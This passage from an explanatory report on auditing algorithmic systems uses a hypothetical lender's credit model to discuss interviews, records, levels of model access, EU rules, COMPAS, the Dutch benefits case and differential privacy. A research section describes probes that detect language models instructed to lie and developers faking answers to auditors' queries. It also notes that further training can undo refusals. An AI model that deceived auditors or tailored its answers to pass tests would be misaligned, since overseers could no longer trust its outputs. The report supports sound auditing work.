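| Developer who chose the target | What else could you have predicted, and why didn't you? | Design notes and emails from that month |
| Manager who set the cut-offs | What evidence would have made you choose 45 instead of 40? | Minutes and loss forecasts from the time |
| Loan officer | When did you last disagree with the score, and what did you do? | The log entry and documents for that application |
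| Appeals clerk | What happens between an appeal arriving and the reply going out? | Twenty appeals, traced from start to finish |
| Supplier's engineer | What did you change in the last release, and whom did you tell? | Release notes and messages to the lender |

The auditor should read the documents first, so that interviews can concentrate on the gaps. The auditor should also choose which officers to interview, because a manager would be tempted to pick the most careful ones. Officers will speak more freely without a manager in the room. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a protected channel for employees to report omissions, which would help those who don't want to raise a problem in an interview.

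The auditor can check some interview answers with simple arithmetic. Suppose officers say they spend 30 minutes on each application in the middle band, and the lender receives 8,000 of these a year. That would take 4,000 hours. If the lender employs two officers who each work 1,600 hours a year, they can spend at most 24 minutes on each application on average, even if they do nothing else. The log may show that they typically decide within two minutes of opening a file. That doesn't prove they accept the score without thinking, since they may read the documents on paper first, so the auditor should watch them work.

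Contradictions between interviewees are useful too. The head of lending might say officers are free to approve anyone in the middle band, while officers say they must justify every approval below 50 to a supervisor. If the written policy matches the head of lending's account, the auditor has found an unwritten rule that could affect one group more than another. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking people for an assessment and then asking whether they might later regret it, which can bring out doubts that a direct question would not.

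### Late, withheld and unverifiable records

Staff often write documents after the event. According to Verma and colleagues, developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow, optional and unnecessary. Raji and colleagues allow internal auditors to write missing documents themselves or require the product team to write them. These documents help future auditors as long as each carries its true date and author. A justification written in 2027 for cut-offs set earlier is evidence only of the lender's thinking in 2027. Auditors can detect backdating by comparing a document with emails from the same period, or by finding figures in it that didn't exist on its stated date.

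A supplier may withhold documents from the deployer. If the lender bought its scoring model, the supplier may refuse to reveal the target or the training data, claiming they are trade secrets, and the lender then can't give this information to the expert. The supplier may also lack information about its own training data. Verma and colleagues report that datasets bought from outside vendors often have poor or inaccurate labels that nobody oversees.

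The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The contract could require the supplier to provide the development documents, announce every change to the model, answer an auditor's questions and keep old versions available. A supplier worried about secrecy could show the documents directly to the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential papers in a closed environment and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

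If the supplier still refuses, the auditor can test the model from outside but should report that its target and training data remain unverified. The auditor can fairly conclude that the lender is making 20,000 decisions a year with a model it can't justify, but not that the lender is hiding a fault.

Sometimes the records exist but nobody can authenticate them. In the early 1970s, employees of Equity Funding, a US financial company, invented thousands of insurance policies and forged the paper files when auditors asked to see a sample. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors had tended to work "around the computer" with manual procedures before the scandal, which helped push companies to build controls into their accounting systems.

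The lender's auditor can compare the logs with records that other people keep for other purposes. Every loan the accounts department paid out should have a logged approval, and each of the 8,600 refusals should have a letter in the mailing system. The lender can also calculate a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the hash with an outsider. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since the deposit, so the auditor still has to check whether the entries were accurate when the lender made them.

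### Whether documentation is only paperwork

Critics of documentation argue that companies will learn to produce good files without building good systems. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". A lender could make itself auditable by hiring someone to fill in templates while its managers went on choosing cut-offs the same way. Documents also take time that engineers could spend on testing, and the five-stage procedure calls for more than a dozen documents. Its inventors tried it only on imaginary projects, so their paper contains no evidence that it prevents harm.

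Advocates of deeper audits accept part of this criticism. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can become "acts of reputation management". *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice. The paper's rough estimate for such an audit of a leading AI company is $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors use documents mainly to decide where to look, and they base their conclusions on direct evidence. That audit might cost $1 million or more.

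The criticism is a good reason not to reward a company merely for having a file, but a weaker reason to do without one, because testing the lender's model can't reveal who chose its target or which alternatives they rejected. To guard against empty paperwork, the auditor can pick ten factual claims from the file, check each against the system, and look for documents that changed a decision. If all 40 of the lender's risk reviews over three years ended in approval without changes, the reviewers probably had no influence.

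## Access to the model: what queries show and what they miss

The auditor needs to use or inspect the lender's scoring model to check the lender's documents against it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into levels, which the table applies to the lender.

| Level | What the lender provides | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
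| Black-box | A page for submitting test applications and seeing the results | Change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal values as well | See some of the steps between an application and its score |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the lender's computers, but not to copy the model | Nearly everything in the next row |
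| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training | Trace how the model produces a score, search for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, decision logs and interviews with staff | Find out why the developer built the model this way and how the lender uses it |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor could receive every document and log and still be unable to query the model.

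A score counts as an output only if the lender shows it. Suppose that moving an applicant from one postcode to another lowers the score by 5 points. If the test page shows only "approve", "refuse" or "send to an officer", the auditor will not see a score fall from 53 to 48. The decision changes only for applicants who start at 61 to 65 or at 40 to 44, because they cross a cut-off. If the page also shows scores, the auditor can see the difference in every pair of applications. An auditor who can only submit queries should therefore insist on seeing the scores.

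Other materials can't replace the trained model. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues explain that the same training data can produce a model that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. Twitter published its recommendation algorithm without the trained parameters. Readers learned that half the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user followed, but Cen and colleagues note that an untrained model alone isn't enough to determine how a system behaves. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to inspecting every component as well. They think black-box access is more than enough in many cases.

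### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues disagree, partly because nobody can try every input. If the lender's model uses ten factors with ten possible values each, there are 10 billion possible applications, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take almost four months. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may never try the rare combination that makes the model fail.

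With white-box access, software can search for that combination directly. For a neural network, it calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each factor would affect the score. It then alters the application step by step in whichever direction lowers the score most. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box methods estimate the same gradient from many queries.

Queries can also mislead. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of both renters and homeowners in group A, but 40% of renters and 80% of homeowners in group B. If half of group B rents, the model approves 60% of that group too, and an auditor who compares only the overall rates will find no gap. A developer who knows which tests auditors will run can change the model's answers to them without correcting the fault.

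Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result. If a fraud filter rejects some applications before the model scores them, the auditor sees only a refusal. This makes faults harder to repair, since the developer can't tell which part to change.

White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tell liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. If software can't predict a user's politics from the model's internal values, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them. Likewise, if the internal values that determine the lender's scores contain no information about an applicant's group, the scores can't differ between groups. Few credit models would pass this test, because income and address often indicate a person's group, and even if one did, the software might have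 missed a pattern.

Much of the argument concerns large general-purpose models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to retrain a model and see which abilities return. A model that only scores loan applications has no such hidden abilities.

### An auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of black-box methods in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil does not have to guess which inputs matter, because the company checks how a system treated real people, using all the historical data it can get from clients or through regulators. O'Neil does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and considers explanations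 of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

O'Neil accepts that black-box methods can't isolate a faulty part or show how to repair it, but thinks neither task is the auditor's job. The auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and engineers find the cause. An auditor paid to make repairs would have a reason to look for problems, or to find only those that are easy to fix.

This dispute is partly about terminology. O'Neil's method uses records of past decisions, which come from the lender's files rather than from queries, so it probably includes what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Those records have two advantages over queries. The lender could not have tailored the decisions to pass the audit's tests, because it made them before anyone designed the tests. The records also include the officers' decisions, which caused the whole gap in the earlier example and which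 even full access to the model would not reveal.

Past decisions are less useful when the lender is about to launch a new model or lend to people it has never served, such as students. It is also hard to determine whether something is wrong separately from why it happened. A reader of O'Neil's post warned that historical data can contain confounding factors that need interpretation, such as a difference in debt between the two groups.

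The two sides mostly ask different questions. O'Neil asks whether a system is harming people it already makes decisions about. Casper and colleagues also ask whether it could fail in ways nobody has seen yet, and what would cause that. The lender's auditor should start with O'Neil's question, because the lender already has thousands of decisions to examine. The questions Casper and colleagues add matter more for a general-purpose model that millions of people can use in ways its developer did not foresee.

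### An experiment on access, data and computing power

The debate over model access left open how much deeper access improves an audit and whether more queries could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured both in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November.

Researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. The probe received only what an auditor with a given level of access would see. They trained it on examples with known answers, then tested it on new ones. They repeated this with more data, deeper access and larger probes, using the number of parameters to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

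The models they audited were also neural networks, which process an input in a series of steps called layers. The hidden layers are those between the input and the output. In the first two tasks, the probe began with only the model's decision, then received the raw score behind it, then the values in each hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, each on its own artificial data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which was the person's group. The researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of parity gaps. The probe had to estimate each classifier's parity gap using 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

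The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the true gap. If the true gap is 0.12 and two estimates are 0.08 and 0.17, they are wrong by 0.04 and 0.05, and the mean absolute error is 0.045.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the lender, a reduction of 0.10 is 10 percentage points, nearly as large as its gap. Deeper access probably helped so little because a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's decisions, and the auditor can already see those decisions. An auditor who is refused access to the internals could ask for more queries instead.

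**Detecting false answers.** An auditor's queries are useful only if the developer returns the model's real answers. In the second task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and had a simulated developer replace some of the classifiers' answers with false but plausible ones. The probe had to tell the false answers from the honest ones.

The measure here was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect detection gives 1.

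With only the model's decisions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

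Deeper access helps because it is harder for a developer to fake many internal values consistently than to change one answer. The lender's auditor can also submit old applications and compare the model's answers with the decisions in the letters that applicants received at the time, a defence the experiment did not test. If the model version and the inputs are the same, any mismatch needs an explanation.

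**Detecting language models' lies.** The last task used four published models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each classified simple statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise classified correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC.

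| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one of the model's hidden layers scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access scored with 3,000. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's model but 0.78 on Mistral's. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for missing layers. A rule that sets the level of access from tests on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

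The probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, the probes did close to chance on two of the models (0.49 and 0.47). When the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts usually made results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor who buys a lie detector should therefore test it on kinds of lie that its maker did not use to train it.

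These figures have limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and learned from artificial data, whereas a real credit model may have hundreds of inputs and correlated errors. The results are also lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. The advantage of white-box access could shrink with a better way of choosing queries, or grow with a better way of reading hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues did not test documents or logs, although they suggest that others could extend the method to them.

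### What official assessors may see in the EU

A contracted auditor has to negotiate for access, but the AI Act gives some official assessors a right to it. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out how a notified body (an approved outside assessor) examines a high-risk system.

| Access | Condition |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider must submit it with the application |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant, but only as far as the assessor's tasks require |
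| More evidence or tests from the provider | The assessor may require them |
| The assessor's own tests | The assessor must run these if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory |
| Premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system | The provider must allow access |
| The model and its parameters | Only if necessary, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |

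Access to the model is also subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. Leaving access to the model until last is reasonable if the assessor wants to measure a fairness gap. It is riskier if the provider might return false answers. The assessor can see the internals only after showing that other methods have failed, and the model's decisions alone may give no sign of a problem. Visits and independent tests reduce this risk.

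Few systems will go through this procedure. Of the uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can be required to go through it. Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, their providers may assess the systems themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or official specifications. The Commission can extend the procedure to other listed uses, including credit scoring, but the lender's auditor currently has no rights under it.

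The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, give similar rights to the assessors of some regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices. They don't require an outside assessment unless product law already does. The assessors may not be ready soon. After the EU agreed the changes, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said authorities might be able to start designating AI assessors in early 2027.

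### Trade secrets

Companies resist deeper access partly because they fear losing trade secrets. Cen and colleagues accept that an auditor with the training data, training procedure and model could recreate the whole system, and think the training procedure would reveal the most. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments tested access to internal values, not source code, but they suggest that input and output testing works well for some questions and badly for others.

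Queries can also reveal confidential information. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary query access to reverse-engineer features of a model or extract its training data. Cen and colleagues suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate for this reason. However, a cap could make a fairness audit much less accurate, since the number of queries had a large effect on the error in the first experiment.

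A cap on queries also can't keep a simple model secret. Suppose the lender uses a points table with ten factors, each divided into five bands. One query gives the score of a reference applicant, and 40 more show how that score changes when each factor is moved, one at a time, to each of its other four bands. After these 41 queries, the auditor can calculate anyone's score. Any cap high enough for a useful audit would let the auditor work out the whole table, so the lender would have to protect it by contract.

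Casper and colleagues propose three ways to give auditors deeper access without letting the model leak:

- **Secure remote access.** The auditor sends an analysis to the company's computers and receives only the results. Alternatively, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones. Some results could still help someone reconstruct the parameters, so the company needs a way to contest a request and have the dispute settled. Designing a service that is both flexible and secure remains difficult.
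- **On-site inspection.** The auditor works with the full model in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Confidentiality terms.** Financial auditors already sign agreements that restrict what they may disclose, and face rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar terms could make a leak by an auditor about as likely as one by an employee. They are unsure whether companies could enforce such terms on visiting auditors as well as they do on staff.

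Being on site doesn't guarantee access to the model. Goyal and colleagues report that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's offices could not query the main model involved. Regulators can have stronger powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office may inspect the systems it supervises, either remotely or on site. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms.

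Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse the auditor access to the model, since the lender can protect them by controlling how the auditor uses it. The contract should specify the level of access and keep the parameters confidential without restricting what the auditor may report about the system's faults. The audit report should also state the level of access, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because finding no problems in 100 queries is much weaker evidence than finding none in a full inspection.

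### Matching access to the question

The auditor can use the table below to request the least access that would answer each question.

| Audit question | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lender approve one group less often? | Outside-the-box: records of all decisions, with each applicant's group | Queries leave out the officers' decisions |
| Do the officers or the model cause the gap? | Outside-the-box: logs of scores and officers' decisions | Final decisions alone combine the two |
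| Does the model itself favour one group? | Black-box, with many realistic applications | A few queries give too large an error |
| Does changing only the postcode affect the score? | Black-box, with scores visible | Approvals and refusals hide changes that cross no cut-off |
| Is the lender returning the model's real answers? | Grey-box, or black-box plus past decisions to compare | Plausible false decisions look the same as real ones |
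| Does a rare combination of details make a complex model fail? | White-box or de facto white-box | Queries may never include that combination |
| Did the developer choose a suitable target? | Outside-the-box: design documents and training data | The model's answers don't reveal the alternatives |
| Does a language model's summary match the bank statements? | Black-box, plus the statements | A fluent summary can still be wrong |
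| Does a language model give answers that contradict what it has learned? | Grey-box, with at least one hidden layer | Detection from text alone varies widely between models |
| Can further training restore dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model? | White-box or de facto white-box, with permission to retrain | The model may refuse every direct request |

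## Access to records of past decisions, and protecting privacy

The auditor needs the lender's records of past decisions to find how much the officers contributed to the 12-point gap. These records also contain applicants' incomes and debts, and sometimes their ethnic origin, so the lender may offer only a sample, selected columns or totals. Some of these restrictions hardly affect an audit, but others can lead the auditor to identify the wrong group.

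### What a usable dataset contains

An audit dataset has one row for every application the lender received in the period. The example below uses the applicant whose refusal the auditor reconstructed earlier.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time | Income 34,800; debt 11,400 | Whether applicants with similar finances got similar results |
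| System version | Model 3.2; cut-offs 40 and 60 | Whether a gap began with a particular change |
| Output | Score 47 | Whether the model or the officers caused a gap |
| Final human decision | Refused by officer 17 | The real approval rates |
| Later outcome | None, because there was no loan | How often the lender's decisions were wrong |
| Group membership | Group B | Any difference between the groups |

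Omitting one column from the dataset can change an audit's conclusion. For example, if the lender replaced its model in July and the dataset doesn't record the model version, auditors could find a 12-point gap for the year without knowing that it was zero before the change and 24 points after.

Outcomes take time to appear. A five-year loan that the lender approved last year still has years to run, so the auditor needs recent applications to measure approval rates and much older loans to measure repayment.

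### COMPAS: a dataset from public records

ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how outsiders can assemble such a dataset without the developer's help. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 the county had scored before trial.

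The scores came without outcomes, so the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. They used the sheriff's classifications for race.

They then compared the scores with new arrests over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

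Some academics and the developer, Northpointe, rejected the finding of bias. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, largely blame such disputes on auditors' poor access to data, but better data would not have settled this one because the two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered. ProPublica's own tables show that a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. The error rates could still differ because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

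Limited data did cause other problems. *Criminal Justice Datasheets* notes that the dataset omits offences outside Broward County, and that people in custody had less opportunity to reoffend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that, when building the two-year dataset, the journalists had mistakenly kept people tracked for less than two years if they had reoffended, but excluded them if they had not. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, but had little effect on the error rates that made the investigation famous.

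The journalists also had no access to the model. ProPublica reported that Northpointe described the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. The journalists could therefore use the dataset to see how the scores differed between groups, but not why.

### Why guessing people's groups is unreliable

ProPublica was lucky that the sheriff recorded race. Many organisations don't, which also affects audits under New York City's hiring law. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, religion or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not gender or age. Even where the law allows a company to ask, some people decline to answer.

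An auditor might try to guess each applicant's group from a name or postcode. Zaccour and colleagues cite research that found such guesses unreliable for measuring differences between groups. Suppose software mislabels a fifth of each of the lender's groups at random:

| | Applicants | Approvals | Apparent approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 13,000 (12,000 from A, 1,000 from B) | 7,680 | 59% |
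| Labelled B | 7,000 (4,000 from B, 3,000 from A) | 3,720 | 53% |

The software assigns 80% of applicants to the correct group, but the measured gap shrinks from 12 points to 6 because each label now covers a mixture of the two groups.

Non-random errors can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose the software labels everyone in group A correctly but also puts 1,000 members of group B in group A because they live in wealthy areas. If the lender approved 800 of those 1,000, the apparent approval rates would be 61% for group A and 40% for group B, a gap of 21 points. An auditor who doesn't know which applicants the software mislabelled can't tell whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the measured one.

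The lender could instead invite applicants to state their group on a separate form that its officers never see. The auditor would then have to check whether the applicants who answered resemble those who did not.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit case

A Dutch investigation had to construct the groups it compared from administrative data. For years, the Dutch benefits office pursued parents harshly over small errors in their childcare benefit claims, and several dozen people complained of discrimination. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then examined whether this treatment fell more heavily on people of foreign origin.

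The institute demanded records on all 527,838 people who received the benefit in 2014 and all 664,036 who received it in 2018. It analysed them at the benefits office, on the office's laptops. The office checked the institute's code but did not see how the institute interpreted the results. The work took well over a year, partly because a second department did not deliver additional data until February 2022.

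The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the benefits office held no information on ethnicity or origin. The institute therefore counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or if their citizen number suggested that they had immigrated since 1989. This method misses people who were born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents and have only Dutch nationality. If the office also treated them more harshly, the institute's figures understate the difference.

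The office used a risk model to select claims for manual checks. In 2014 it selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin. The institute expressed the difference as an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of selection by the other's. A group's odds are the number selected divided by the number not selected, so the ratio is (2.69 / 97.31) / (0.33 / 99.67), or about 8.4. By 2018 it had fallen to 5.7. When the institute combined all the types of check it studied, the ratio for 2014 was only 2.2, because rates of the most common type differed less between the groups. The overall difference persisted when the institute compared people of the same sex, or people who used the same kind of childcare.

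Some of the data were poor. Parents could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford if the office labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Staff recorded this label only in free-text notes, with no standard wording. The institute searched the notes and found the label for 3.25% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.48% of other recipients in 2014, but warned that its search could have missed some cases and wrongly included others.

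Under EU case law, the institute had to consider everyone subject to the rules and compare the share affected in each group. It did not need the model's code or an explanation of the difference. A large enough difference creates a presumption of discrimination. To rebut it, the benefits office must prove in each case that it acted lawfully, and it would need detailed records to do so.

### What the AI Act allows

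The institute could demand records because it is a public body with legal powers. A lender needs a legal basis for using sensitive data to test its own system for bias. The AI Act originally gave that basis only to providers of high-risk systems. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems. Fazlioglu (2026) reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, so organisations need not wait for the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027.

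Article 4a applies only when using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of necessity, but the Council and Parliament insisted on the stricter one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
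- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
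- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Read literally, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties would stop a lender from showing applicants' ethnic origin to the firm it hired to look for ethnic bias. The article doesn't define "other parties", so a lender might argue that a contractor working on its instructions is not one. A safer arrangement is for the lender's authorised staff to run the auditor's code and hand over only the totals. Another GDPR exception, such as explicit consent, could also be the basis for using the data instead of Article 4a.

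The article allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to, and it gives outsiders no rights. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticises the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data, unlike the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers obtain data from large online platforms.

### An experiment on restricted data

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much worse an audit becomes when the auditor receives less than the full records. They simulated audits for racial bias with two public datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and the other covering 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. For each dataset, they trained a model on 70% of the records to predict reoffending within three years (Georgia) or public health insurance coverage (New York), and set aside the other 30% for the audit. They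 repeated this with 100 random splits.

In the reoffending case, the researchers measured the parity gap. In the health case, they averaged the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. Both models treated the groups fairly similarly, so the researchers also created versions with a large disparity by changing which group people belonged to.

The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access:

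| Access | What the auditor received |
|---|---|
| Totals only | A confusion matrix for each group |
| Records with outputs | Individual records, plus the model's predictions or the ability to query it |
| Records without outputs | Individual records and the model's type and settings, but not the model |

With the last kind, the auditor had to build a copy of the model. In a similar real case, the French group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt a fraud-detection model that the family benefits agency used and tested it on invented families.

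The researchers then degraded the data in five ways. They reduced the number of records, removed some of the model's inputs, deleted values only for the disadvantaged group, replaced real records with synthetic ones, and added random noise to totals. They compared each result with the 95% confidence interval from the full audit. The table gives the share of estimates that fell inside that interval when the auditor had records with outputs. The ranges cover both datasets and both levels of disparity.

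| Restriction | Estimates that agreed with the full audit |
|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 64% to 72% |
| 20% of the records | 50% to 59% |
| 3% of the records | 18% to 24% |
| One input missing | 12% to 93% |
| 1% of key values missing in one group | 49% to 95% |
| 20% of key values missing in one group | under 1% to 24% |
| Synthetic records | under 1% to 7% |

Cutting the number of records in the sample by 70% lowered agreement from 100% to 68% on average. Small samples could even reverse the finding. In one case with a true gap of 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. Reversals were very unlikely when the disparity was large, but small samples could still greatly overstate or understate it.

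The researchers removed inputs, starting with the least important. Estimates became unreliable after they removed five to seven minor inputs in the reoffending case, but only two or three in the health case. Removing a single important input could mislead an auditor, usually by making a large disparity look smaller. This matters when the auditor runs the model on the incomplete records. The measured disparity does not change if the lender removes columns only after scoring everyone and supplies those original scores. Auditors often don't know which inputs a model uses, so they may not notice that one is missing. The lender's auditor should therefore ask for the full list.

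**Unevenly missing values.** Deleting values only for the disadvantaged group made a disparity appear where there was none, and slightly reduced a large one. With only 1% of key values missing, an average of 72% of estimates agreed with the full audit, but only 25% did when the auditor had to rebuild the model. At the lender, people in group B might leave "years at address" blank more often, so the auditor should count the blanks in each group before calculating anything else.

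**Synthetic records.** A generator learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial records that resemble them statistically. All four generators tested made disparities look smaller than they were. In data from one of them, PrivBayes, the groups appeared equal whether the real disparity was small or large. A lender that supplied such data could appear open while hiding the problem the auditor was looking for. The result also helps a lender show that it meets Article 4a's condition on synthetic data.

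Rebuilding the model could work, but it required more data because the auditor used 70% of the records for training. In the reoffending case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records for 90% of the estimates to agree with the full audit.

The researchers tested only two groups and yes-or-no predictions, and assumed that the auditor knew everyone's group and outcome. They also tested each restriction separately, and expect that a dataset with several of these faults would probably be useless.

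### Differential privacy

Adding noise to totals worked much better than the other restrictions. Exact totals can reveal personal information. If a lender publishes that it refused 2,600 people in group B, and the figure rises to 2,601 after it adds one more applicant from that group, anyone who knows who that applicant was can tell they were refused. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random amount to each total before release.

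A number called the privacy budget, written ε, controls how much noise the lender adds. Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. At a budget of 0.5 that factor is 1.65, and at 0.05 it is 1.05, which gives stronger protection. In the method the researchers used, the noise on each count has an average size of 1/ε, so it is 2 people at a budget of 0.5 and 20 at 0.05. Here is one possible release for the lender's group B:

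| | True total | Budget 0.5 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,400 | 2,403 | 2,371 |
| Refused | 2,600 | 2,599 | 2,618 |
| Approval rate | 48.0% | 48.0% | 47.5% |

The noise added to protect privacy does not grow with the size of the group, so it barely affects figures for 5,000 people but can badly distort those for a small branch. Suppose a branch approved 24 of 50 applicants, or 48%. With a privacy budget of 0.05, the lender might release counts of 42 approvals and 14 refusals, which would give an approval rate of 75%.

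When Zaccour and colleagues used all the audit records, every estimate from noisy totals agreed with the full audit at a privacy budget of 0.5. They conclude that noisy totals remain reliable, meaning that the auditor is very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion, at a budget of about 0.5 for 1,000 people and 0.05 for more than 5,000. This is a looser test than agreement with the full audit. With 1,000 people and a budget of 0.5, only 8% to 63% of estimates fell within the full audit's interval. The small sample probably caused most of this disagreement, since small samples without noise also agreed poorly.

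For a simple comparison of approval rates, the lender's auditor may therefore get a more precise estimate from noisy totals for everyone than from exact records for a few. With a privacy budget of 0.5, noisy totals for all 20,000 applicants would put the gap within a fraction of a percentage point of 12 points. A random sample of 1,000 records would include about 250 people from group B and give a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. However, noisy totals may not show whether the lender meets the 0.80 threshold for the impact ratio, because its ratio is exactly 0.80 and the noise could move it to either side.

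### What totals cannot answer

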